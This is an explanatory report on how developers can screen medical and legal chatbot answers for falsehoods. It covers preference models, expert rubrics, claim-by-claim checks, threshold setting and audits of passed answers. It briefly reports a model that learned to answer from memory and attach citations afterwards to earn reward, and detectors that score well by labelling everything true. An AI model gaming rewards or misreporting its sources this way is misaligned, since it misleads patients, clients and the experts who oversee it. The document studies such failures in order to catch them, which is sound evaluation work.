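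The lengths in the table caused a second problem. Most of the models in this experiment had no scoring layer, so the researchers scored each answer by the probability the language model gave it. The usual score is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, which are all negative. If the average is −0.5 per token, an 11-token refusal scores −5.5 and a 94-token answer scores −47, so the refusal scores higher whatever the passages contain. On the legal pairs, Franzone and colleagues divided the sum by the number of tokens, which removes this effect from the score. But the training pairs still set short stock refusals against long answers, so a model could learn to tell them apart by their form instead of by the evidence.

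The researchers therefore had a language model, Ministral-8B, rewrite the short texts. It expanded correct refusals into two or three sentences explaining what was missing. Where the worse answer was a needless refusal, they instructed the model to replace it with a confident answer from general knowledge that ignored the passages. Those pairs now compare an answer based on the evidence with one that isn't, instead of penalising excessive caution. This is closer to what a screen needs, although nobody checked whether the general-knowledge answers were false.

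The researchers trained Ministral-8B itself by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

| Training data | Accuracy on the legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench pairs | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs, original lengths | 61.9% |
| Legal pairs, balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

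The gain of 25.6 points probably overstates the improvement. The researchers rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, using Ministral-8B to write both sets of replacements, so a model could raise its accuracy by learning to recognise the style of the rewrites.

Tests on other material are better evidence. Untuned open models scored between 54% and 62% on ContextualJudgeBench. Ministral-8B rose from 56.8% to 72.7% there after training on both sets, although some of its training pairs came from the same benchmark. On 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, each with the relevant statute, it rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training it had answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "no". Afterwards it was right on 74% of those and 61% of the others. (These two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, slightly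 less than the paper reports.)

Other results were weaker. On 117 US bar exam questions, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained less than three points on the housing questions. The evidence that this training carries over to another country's law therefore comes mainly from one model and one fairly simple test.

No lawyer checked the labels. Franzone and colleagues had three more language models label all the answers, and 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner. Most of that agreement comes from pairs that depend only on whether a text is a refusal, which is easy to judge, and 99.8% of those pairs kept their winner. The other 263 pairs depend on reading the law. By subtraction, only about 62% of them kept their winner, and most of the rest became ties. The researchers say that legal experts should validate a sample.

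### Supported answers can be false

A source check can only establish that an answer agrees with the documents. Suppose the search program retrieves an old childcare book that recommends putting babies to sleep on their fronts. An answer that repeats this advice is fully supported by the book, but doctors now recommend putting babies to sleep on their backs because sleeping face down raises the risk of sudden infant death. A contextual preference model can catch this error only if it also draws on its own medical knowledge.

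An answer can also be true but unsupported. For example, if the retrieved pages discuss only ibuprofen, they don't support an answer that correctly gives 4 grams as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Flagging that answer takes up a minute of an expert's time. Letting the childcare advice through could do much more harm, so experts should spend their time deciding which documents the search program may use and removing those that go out of date.

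An answer can also combine a true conclusion with a false reason. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a model that correctly recommends a heart drug but gives a figure of 38% for the reduction in events, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who relied on that figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss an alternative.

In practice, answers that are better supported by their sources do not seem to be more accurate. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations, and they found no relation between how well a summary's statements were supported and how accurate it was. The study may understate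 the link between support and accuracy, because errors in measuring either one would obscure it, and the automatic checker could score only about half of the statements.

### Grading against an expert's list

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should and shouldn't contain. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. One criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total of those points divided by the maximum possible:

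score = points for criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and −8 points. An answer that meets the first and the last scores (7 − 8)/12, or about −8%. An expert reviewer can see which criterion caused the low score, which a single preference score doesn't show.

Automatic graders match physicians about as well as physicians match one another. Agnoli and colleagues compared OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 3,000 examples. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria) was 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), another automatic grader scored 0.930 and individual physicians averaged 0.904.

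Matching the physicians on HealthBench is a low standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them. The evidence-traceable benchmark paper also cautions against reading its grader's lead as an advantage on the criteria about evidence, where the physicians' judgements were ambiguous.

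Reliability also depends on which model does the grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared several language models' grades with physicians' grades on Chinese medical cases. The three best models had a macro-F1 below 0.6 on 5% to 7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did so on over 28%. Language models can also be stricter than physicians. In *MedRealMM* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, physicians were more willing to award positive points.

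### Errors the rubric's writer did not foresee

These comparisons show whether a grader applies the rubric properly, but not whether the rubric covers the errors in an answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one model answer medical questions and another insert a single error into each answer. The errors included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. A grader then scored both versions of each answer with the same rubric.

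On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, adding an error to an answer often didn't change its score. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe original. A physician can write a criterion against doubling the warfarin dose but can't list every dangerous number that a language model might produce.

The inserted errors were mostly serious. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of answers, two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. For the other 20%, an unchanged score may have been reasonable.

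Graders detect more false answers when the criteria are specific. In a separate experiment with correct and false answers to 490 questions, Farrow and colleagues used rubrics that a language model had written with access to the relevant medical facts. Judging from their figures, the correct answer scored higher in about 77% of pairs with the hardest false answers. When the researchers removed every criterion that checked a specific fact, this share fell to about 47%, and 39% of pairs tied. Broad criteria such as relevance and completeness contributed little. With a generic rubric, the result depended much more on the grading model's existing knowledge.

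Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria aimed at the known types of error and, separately, checking answers against retrieved documents. Both methods caught some of the missed errors but also flagged original answers. Some of those flags may have been justified, since the originals came from a language model and could contain mistakes.

The cost of expert-written rubrics is a bigger obstacle for a screen. A rubric can grade any number of answers, but only to the question it was written for, and patients and clients ask new questions that have no rubric. The reference answers that helped LLM judges in the tests by Huang and colleagues have the same limitation. Expert-written rubrics are therefore most useful for comparing generators before deployment, or for recurring questions.

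Language models can write rubrics for new questions. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used Kendall's tau to compare how clinicians' rubrics and a model's rubrics ranked the same ten outputs. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician and the model. In the last three, agreement between a clinician and the model (0.42 to 0.46) matched or slightly exceeded agreement between two clinicians (0.38 to 0.43), partly because clinicians agreed less with one another than before.

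Another option is to generate the criteria from published clinical guidelines, as *GAPS* (2025) does. It criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. Using guidelines gives the reviewer a document to check, but it can't help with questions that the guidelines don't cover.

Experts still have to validate the grader. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each made 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. At ten seconds per decision, that would take each group about 230 hours in total. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, two oncology fellows graded 424 criteria for 40 questions. At the same speed, each would need about 70 minutes. A check of this size can expose a very poor grader but is too small to measure rare failures.

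### A separate score for truthfulness

Experts can instead mark each answer as truthful or untruthful, and the developer can train a model to predict the verdict. If p is the probability the model gives to "truthful", the loss for one answer is

loss = −ln p if the expert marked it truthful, and −ln(1 − p) if not

Each answer is judged separately, so scores can be compared across questions, and two false answers can both score low, as they should in the electrocardiogram cases. Unlike a rubric, the trained model can also score answers to new questions.

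Training the model on expert-labelled answers takes far more expert time at the start. If two experts each spend five minutes on every answer, labelling 5,000 answers takes 833 hours. The labels will also reflect the experts' disagreements, and the model will probably do worst on subjects missing from those 5,000 answers.

A cheaper design adds the truthfulness score to an ordinary preference model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a network that turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, f. Each attribute, such as helpfulness or correctness, has its own weights wₖ, and its score is

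rₖ = wₖ · f

The developer trains one of the scores on ordinary rankings, and so needs detailed ratings for only some answers. The paper assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference, because better answers are usually more helpful, correct and coherent at once.

That assumption is reasonable for predicting preferences, but it causes a problem for detecting falsehoods. If the true answers in the training data are usually also the clearer ones, the output labelled "truthfulness" could end up measuring clarity instead. Ordinary preference data can't show which one it measures, because the chosen answer is often better in several ways.

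Perturbation tests can check whether a score labeled "truthfulness" measures truthfulness. When an expert edits a response to make one true claim false, the truthfulness score should fall more reliably than the scores for helpfulness or clarity. If the helpfulness score distinguishes the two versions just as well, the separate truthfulness score doesn't improve detection.

A reward model trained on clearly factual labels can still learn a political preference. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained small reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning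 statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

The researchers had already removed the little political content they found in the training data. To test whether style explained the slant, they also trained a simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. Style might explain the slant for the everyday facts, but not for the other three datasets. The slant is also hard to explain as knowledge of the facts, because it was strongest on labour unions and reversed on taxation and the death penalty, where much of the disagreement is about values.

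Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, so truthfulness training may not be the original cause. The experiment used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and language models wrote the political statements. Developers still have reason to check that a truthfulness score doesn't favor one side on questions with no single right answer. In medicine, that means scoring pairs of treatments that experts consider equally defensible and checking that neither kind consistently scores higher.

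### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checking splits an answer into separate statements and drops those that make no factual claim. It then finds evidence for each remaining statement, judges whether the evidence supports it, and combines these judgments.

Chen and colleagues used this method to train a medical model that searches for its own evidence. Every claim in its explanation had to cite at least one retrieved passage. A second model estimated the probability that each cited passage supported the claim and kept the highest:

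support(claim) = highest probability of support among the passages it cites

If any claim scored below a fixed threshold, the whole explanation received a penalty, and the model got no credit for a correct answer. Otherwise, the reward for support was the average of the claims' scores. Good claims therefore couldn't make up for a bad one, although they could under the FactGRPO reward that Amatya and colleagues tested.

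Rewarding only correct final answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims without a supporting citation from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When the reward also included the claim check, that share fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. The final evaluation used GPT-5.5 rather than the model that had supplied the rewards, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting one checker. The citation figures measure whether the cited passages support the claims, so a claim backed by an outdated passage would still count as supported.

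Small error rates add up when an answer has many claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 64% of sound answers with 20 claims (1 − 0.95²⁰). Flagging every answer with a rejected claim would then send most sound answers to the experts.

Existing checkers can be much less accurate than that. Agnoli and colleagues used a model called HallOumi to check the statements in Google's summaries and compared its labels with those of human coders on 100 statements. The labels matched on 81. Of the 19 mismatches, 16 were statements that the coders considered supported and HallOumi rejected. The reported agreement implies that HallOumi rejected either 24% or 35% of all the statements that the coders considered supported, depending on how common those were in the sample. Even at 24%, it would reject at least one claim in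 94% of answers with ten supported claims.

HallOumi can still help a reviewer see where to look. One of Google's summaries advised keeping a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages gave that advice, and both HallOumi and the coders caught it. An expert who sees that sentence marked can judge it in seconds without rereading the whole answer.

Splitting an answer can also change its meaning. "The client can still sue" may be true only if the builder concealed the fault, which the answer says in the next sentence. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which a checker treated text that reported someone else's error as if it asserted the error. If a medical answer warns that "some websites give the limit as 8 grams, which is wrong," such a checker could flag it for the claim it corrects. Three other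 capable models made the same mistake when the researchers scored them in the same way, so the fault lay in the question put to the checker. The question should be whether the answer asserts the claim, and the checker should see the surrounding text.

Omissions are harder to fix, because a missing warning about a drug interaction leaves no claim to check. A rubric catches the omission if its writer thought of that interaction, and a truthfulness score might catch it if experts marked similar answers as misleading. The developer can also ask a model to list the warnings a safe answer needs before showing it the answer, then have it check for each one. A pharmacist would have to review a sample of those lists, since a model without information about the interaction will also leave it out.

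## Setting up a screen and checking that it works

Claim checks, truthfulness scores and ordinary preference models all produce a number, but the developer still has to decide which answers an expert will read. That decision depends on the model, how common false answers are, and how many reviews the hospital or law firm can afford.

### The error, its frequency and the budget

The developer should first write down what counts as an error. For a medical chatbot, an error could be any false or misleading claim that might change what a patient does. A wrong maximum dose would count, but a wrong year for a drug's approval usually wouldn't. Without a written definition, reported errors could rise just because the experts have become stricter.

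To estimate how common these errors are, the developer needs a random sample of unscreened answers. If experts find 40 false answers among 500, the base rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The developer also needs a separate estimate for each field, because a generator may be wrong much more often about inheritance than about common drugs.

The budget is the number of answers that experts can review. At five minutes each, ten hours a week pays for 120 reviews.

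### A worked example

The following calculation assumes a preference model with 78% pairwise accuracy, the accuracy of Skywork-Qwen-8B on the Chinese legal pairs collected by Huang and colleagues. This figure is only a plausible starting point, because each pair compared a better answer with a worse one, but not always a true one with a false one. The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and false answers.

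Let d be the gap between the average scores of sound and false answers to the same question, measured in standard deviations. Then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An accuracy of 78% corresponds to d = 1.09.

A screen compares answers to different questions, so the prompt offset also affects the scores. If the offset varies as much as the scores of answers to one question, the standard deviation of scores across questions is √2 times as large. The gap between sound and false answers then shrinks to 1.09 / √2 = 0.77 standard deviations, and the chance that a random sound answer outscores a random false one falls to Φ(0.77 / √2), or about 71%.

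The developer now sets the threshold so that the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that the screen flags, is 10%. That threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average sound answer. The screen's sensitivity, the share of false answers that it flags, is

Φ(−1.28 + 0.77) = Φ(−0.51) ≈ 30%

For 1,000 answers with a base rate of 8%, this gives:

| | False | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
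| Flagged | 24 | 92 | 116 |
| Passed | 56 | 828 | 884 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Experts reviewing 116 answers at random would find about 9 false ones, so the screen helps them find more than twice as many with the same number of reviews. It is still far too weak to be used to certify the answers it passes, because about 6.3% of them are false, compared with 8% of all answers before screening.

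Precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, is 24/116, or 21%. It depends heavily on the base rate. With the same model and threshold, it would be 3% if 1% of answers were false and 57% if 30% were. A developer who tests a screen on equal numbers of sound and false answers will therefore see much higher precision than the reviewers will.

When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate also determines most of the workload. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1.5%, the filter sends them 750.

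### Other detectors at the same review cost

A developer could use the same 116 reviews with another detector. The fairest comparison would be to run a preference model, an LLM judge, a source check and a consistency check on the same medical or legal answers, then count how many false answers each finds for the same number of reviews. None of the studies below does this. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compares 16 detectors but measures computing time, not experts' time.

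The closest evidence comes from reward models trained on correctness labels instead of preferences. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a Chinese search engine. Annotators could search the web to judge whether each sentence of an answer was true. The table shows the F1 score for finding false sentences.

| Reward model | F1 for false sentences |
|---|---|
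| Trained on the correctness of whole answers | 0.26 |
| Trained on the correctness of each sentence | 0.32 |
| Also trained to check sources and explain its verdict | 0.34 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.34 |

These scores are low, even though the training directly targeted correctness. About 87% of the answers in the data were correct. If 13% of sentences were false, flagging every sentence would already score 0.23. The first model was at a disadvantage because the researchers applied its score for the whole answer to every sentence.

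Reinforcement learning improved detection only when the researchers added a bonus for catching false sentences. Rewarding correct verdicts alone made detection worse. With so few false sentences in the data, a model can earn most of that reward by labeling every sentence true.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar result when they tested Med-PRM-Reward, an existing model that scores each step of medical reasoning. In reasoning with planted redundancy, it caught 81% of the faulty steps but accepted only 41% of the sound ones. Redundant reasoning can still be true, so this is weak evidence about detecting untruthful answers.

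*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) compared reward models with the generator's own estimate of its confidence. Both worked about equally well for choosing the best of 16 answers. Because this test only compared answers to the same question, it doesn't show which would be the better screen.

Consistency checks involve putting the same question to the generator several times and measuring how much its answers differ. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between the answers, while semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, which are false answers in which the generator makes up something different each time. It would miss a medical misconception that the generator repeats every time.

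Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the preference model in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.71. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on small generators' answers to trivia questions. For one generator, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.72, semantic entropy 0.69, and a simple measure of shared words 0.84. That generator answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

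Such figures also depend on how correctness is judged. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the average AUROC of Eigenscore, a consistency method, fell from 0.76 to 0.69 when a language model, rather than a word-overlap measure, judged correctness.

LLM judges that can read the source text seem to do better. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested nine small judges, each given the source, the question and the answer. The best judge had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.91 on three datasets. These figures measure only whether the source supports an answer.

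The last column below converts these results into the number of false answers found in 116 reviews. It uses the worked example's base rate and its assumption that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The LLM judge without sources is Claude Opus 4.7, which chose correctly on 87% of the legal pairs. Its AUROC is calculated the same way as the preference model's.

| Detector | AUROC | False answers found |
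|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 9 |
| Consistency across repeated answers | 0.69–0.72 | 23–26 |
| Preference model | 0.71 | 24 |
| LLM judge without sources | 0.79 | 33 |
| Small LLM judge with sources | 0.79–0.91 | 33–53 |

The rows use different questions and standards of correctness, so the table can help in choosing which detectors to try but not in ranking them. Claude also saw both legal answers together, which isn't possible for a screen that receives one answer at a time.

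A developer can make a direct comparison using rejection accuracy, a measure from *Verify when Uncertain* (2025). It is the accuracy of the answers that remain after a detector sets aside a fixed share. In the worked example, setting aside 116 answers raises accuracy from 92% to 93.7%. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) makes a similar comparison, mostly on reasoning and software tasks. Under its own method, the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence contained 50% of all errors, compared with 45% when the model stated its confidence.

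*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 for a detector that finds the false words in answers already known to be wrong. Such a detector would help a reviewer find the error in a flagged answer, but this score doesn't measure how well it chooses which answers to flag.

### Making scores comparable across questions

The worked example assumes that the prompt offset causes about half of the variation in scores, which is realistic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts explained 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on one dataset, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Prompt differences also explained 46% and 50% of the variation in scores from the two commercial LLM judges they tested.

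A threshold set on one dataset can keep a very different share of answers in another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six models, using a threshold that kept the top 30% of answers in half of a dataset. It kept 26% to 35% of answers in the other half, but for five of the models it kept 46% to 60% of answers in a different dataset.

In the worked example, removing the offset completely would raise the sensitivity from 30% to 42% at the same false-alarm rate, so the screen would catch 34 false answers instead of 24. One way to approximate this is to generate several other answers to the same question and subtract their average score from the score of the answer being checked. With four other answers, the average still varies randomly, so the screen would catch about 30 false answers.

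This subtraction assumes that the generator's typical answer is equally good for every question. If the generator repeats a misconception about a rare disease in every answer, the false answers will all score about the same. Subtracting the average then removes their shared low score, which was the only sign of the error.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski observed a similar effect with helpfulness. After they subtracted the average, the 454 highest-scoring answers included 28 to 91 more from the third of prompts with the worst answers. When they used separate data to choose how much of the average to subtract, the best amount was almost always zero.

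*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) also found that differences between questions carry useful information. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The worked example treats the offset as pure noise, so it may be too pessimistic for a model that scores answers lower on questions the generator often gets wrong. A developer should measure sensitivity with and without subtracting the offset, using answers that experts have judged, and keep whichever version catches more errors.

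Expert verdicts can also turn scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that

P(answer is sound) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

In the worked example, with scores measured in standard deviations from the average sound answer, a is 0.77 and b is 2.74. An answer at the threshold of −1.28 has an 85% chance of being sound. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve.

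Both methods assume that an answer with a higher score is never less likely to be true. That assumption fails if the highest-scoring answers are often false, as they can be after optimisation. According to the guide, a single fit also can't work for all kinds of question. Fitting each field separately corrects for differences between medicine and law, but not for differences between medical questions.

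A developer who is still collecting rankings can anchor the score for each question. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the labeller reject all the answers. If R is the score of an answer, the model sets

P(labeller chooses answer i) = e^R(i) / (1 + sum of e^R over all the answers)

The 1 in the denominator represents the option to reject everything, which has a fixed score of 0. An answer with a positive score is therefore more likely to be chosen than rejected, whatever the question. In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, a system that used 0 as its threshold and could decline to answer accepted 70% fewer bad outputs than ordinary best-of-n selection.

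For a screen, experts should judge the answers and be instructed to reject any that are false or misleading. Rho and Lee also warn against balancing the data afterwards. If experts reject 10% of single answers and the developer resamples the data to raise that share to 50%, every score falls by about 2.2, which could push most sound answers below zero.

### Choosing a threshold for each field

The threshold should depend on the cost of a miss compared with the cost of a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an expert's time, while a miss may injure a patient or lose a case. If a miss costs L times as much as a false alarm, and p is the probability that an answer is false, flagging the answer is worthwhile when p × L is greater than 1 − p. This happens when

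p > 1 / (1 + L)

The table applies this rule to the worked example.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Flag if the chance of falsehood exceeds | Answers flagged per 1,000 | False answers caught, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 22 | 7 |
| 6 | 14% | 127 | 26 |
| 20 | 5% | 648 | 69 |
| 50 | 2% | 940 | 79 |

The 10% false-alarm rate used earlier is about right if a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm. For a question where an error could kill someone, that ratio is much too low. At a ratio of 50, the model's scores are too uncertain to rule out many outputs, so experts would have to read almost all of them and the screen would save little work.

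If the budget doesn't cover all the answers that this rule flags, experts should review those with the highest expected harm, which is the probability that an answer is false multiplied by the harm a missed error would cause. An answer about an insulin dose with a 5% chance of being false and a harm score of 100 has an expected harm of 5, so it should be reviewed before an answer about vitamin tablets with a 20% chance and a score of 10, which has an expected harm of 2.

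Setting a threshold accurately takes many expert verdicts. With 200 sound answers, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 80 false answers, a measured sensitivity of 30% has a margin of about 10 points, and if 8% of answers are false, experts would have to judge about 1,000 answers to find those 80. Smaller fields may have to share a threshold until experts have judged enough answers.

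Planting errors is an easier way to get false answers, but it overstates how well the screen works. Malik and colleagues found that reward models performed worst when the wrong answers came from ordinary prompts rather than from instructions to make subtle mistakes. The final threshold should therefore be based on errors the generator makes without being told to.

*ConformalGuard* recommends conformal prediction for controlling false alarms. The developer takes n answers that experts have found sound, counts how many (k) score as low as the new answer or lower, and calculates

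(k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 99 sound answers for comparison, the screen flags a new answer if at most nine of them score as low or lower. This keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 10% without assuming that scores are normally distributed, provided that new sound answers come from the same mix as the 99. It does not guarantee any level of sensitivity, so a useless detector could also meet the target.

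### What to do with flagged and passed answers

The safest course is to withhold a flagged answer until an expert has approved or corrected it. If a patient needs a reply immediately, the chatbot can say that it can't answer reliably and refer the patient to a pharmacist or doctor.

Replacing flagged answers automatically is riskier. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a choice between accepting an answer and generating another. But generating new answers until one passes selects by score and, like best-of-n selection, helps least on questions the generator usually gets wrong.

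Developers can also repair the parts of an answer that a detector marks. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ways of doing this on 916 flagged answers. Deleting the marked claims reduced unsupported content most, while having a language model rewrite them kept the most content. No people judged the results, and the paper warns that a system can always improve its score for unsupported content by deleting more. In a medical answer, this could remove a warning that the source happened not to mention.

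Passed answers shouldn't carry a label such as "verified", because one in 16 would be false in the worked example. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee can set a limit on the share of errors among the passed answers. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a conformal method for this and reports that it kept errors below the chosen limit in its tests. A good detector can meet such a limit and still pass most answers. With the weak detector in the worked example, keeping errors below 2% would mean passing only about 140 of the 1,000 answers and sending the other 860 to experts.

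### Auditing the answers that pass

Reviewing only the flagged answers measures the screen's precision, but not how many false answers it misses. In the worked example, experts find 24 false answers among the flagged ones. If nobody checks the rest, these are the only known errors, and the screen appears to have caught 100% of them. If complaints reveal four more among the unflagged answers, the apparent sensitivity falls to 24/28, or 86%, which is still far above the true sensitivity of 30%.

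Experts therefore need to read a random sample of the passed answers. A sample of 300 would contain about 19 false ones, which implies 19/300 × 884 ≈ 56 misses in total. The estimated sensitivity is then

24 / (24 + 56) = 30%

The estimate is rough, because the true share of false answers among those passed could be between about 4% and 9%. Sensitivity could therefore be between 23% and 41%.

If experts find no errors in 300 passed answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. This is the rate p at which a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 5% of the time:

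(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

If a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. Even a rate of 1% would leave about nine false answers among the 884. The bound also assumes that experts notice every error. If they notice 80%, a bound of 1% rises to 1.25%.

At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing the flagged answers. The developer can spread the audit over several weeks, or sample more heavily where errors are likely or especially harmful. If experts read half of the passed answers about drug doses and a tenth of the rest, the developer needs to count each false answer found in the first group as two and each in the second as ten to estimate the overall error rate correctly.

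Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random checks to adjust the threshold continuously. Experts review every answer that scores below the threshold and a fixed share of those above it. Each time they find a false answer, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

where η sets the size of the steps, α is the share of false answers that the developer is willing to let through unreviewed, and π is the chance that this answer would be reviewed. Suppose α is 20% and experts check 5% of passed answers. A false answer found among the flagged ones has π = 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.2η. One found by a random check has π = 0.05 and raises it by 15η, because it probably represents about 20 false answers that passed.

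Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of false answers that escape review approaches α, even if the generator or the questions change. It differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the share of passed answers that experts check and n is the expected number of false answers. With η and γ both at 0.05, the limit is 10 percentage points when n is 400, which takes 5,000 answers if 8% are false.

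Even with the guarantee, a weak detector leaves experts with many answers to review. In the worked example, they would have to review about 550 of every 1,000 answers to catch 80% of the false ones. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that experts correct every error they review, and they tested the method on tasks such as screening harmful requests, not on medical or legal answers.

### Drift and experts who defer to the screen

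A threshold can become wrong when the generator, the preference model or the mix of questions changes. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for two generators with how well those generators did in human votes. The scores and votes differed more on factual questions than on mathematics or creative writing. A threshold set on one generator's factual answers may therefore work poorly for another's.

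Retraining the scoring model can have the same effect. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied models that predict the results of actions. The researchers set a threshold on a model's predicted probabilities, then trained the model further on comparisons. When they kept the old threshold, wrongful rejections rose from 1.7% to about 13%. Choosing a new threshold removed that increase, so the further training had mainly shifted the scores.

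Counting the flagged answers each week is an easy check on the screen. In the worked example, the count would usually vary between about 96 and 136 per 1,000 by chance alone. A count within that range is only mildly reassuring, because false answers can become more common and also score higher, leaving the count about the same.

Experts may also start to rely on the screen. About four out of five flagged answers in the worked example are sound, so a tired reviewer may start approving them without much thought. Another may assume that the flags are justified and reject sound answers. Reviewers may also assume that answers that passed the screen contain no errors.

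This last kind of deference also makes the screen look better in the audit than it is. Suppose experts notice every error in flagged answers but, because they trust the screen, only 60% of those in passed answers. They would estimate 33 misses instead of 56, and a sensitivity of 42% instead of 30%.

The developer can reduce this problem by mixing flagged answers and randomly chosen passed answers in one queue, without showing scores or flags. Highlighting suspicious claims saves the reviewer time, but the highlights should appear only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. The queue should include some answers whose errors other experts have already confirmed. If a reviewer catches only 14 of 20 such errors, the developer knows that the audit is missing errors too, and can have a second expert read some of the answers independently.
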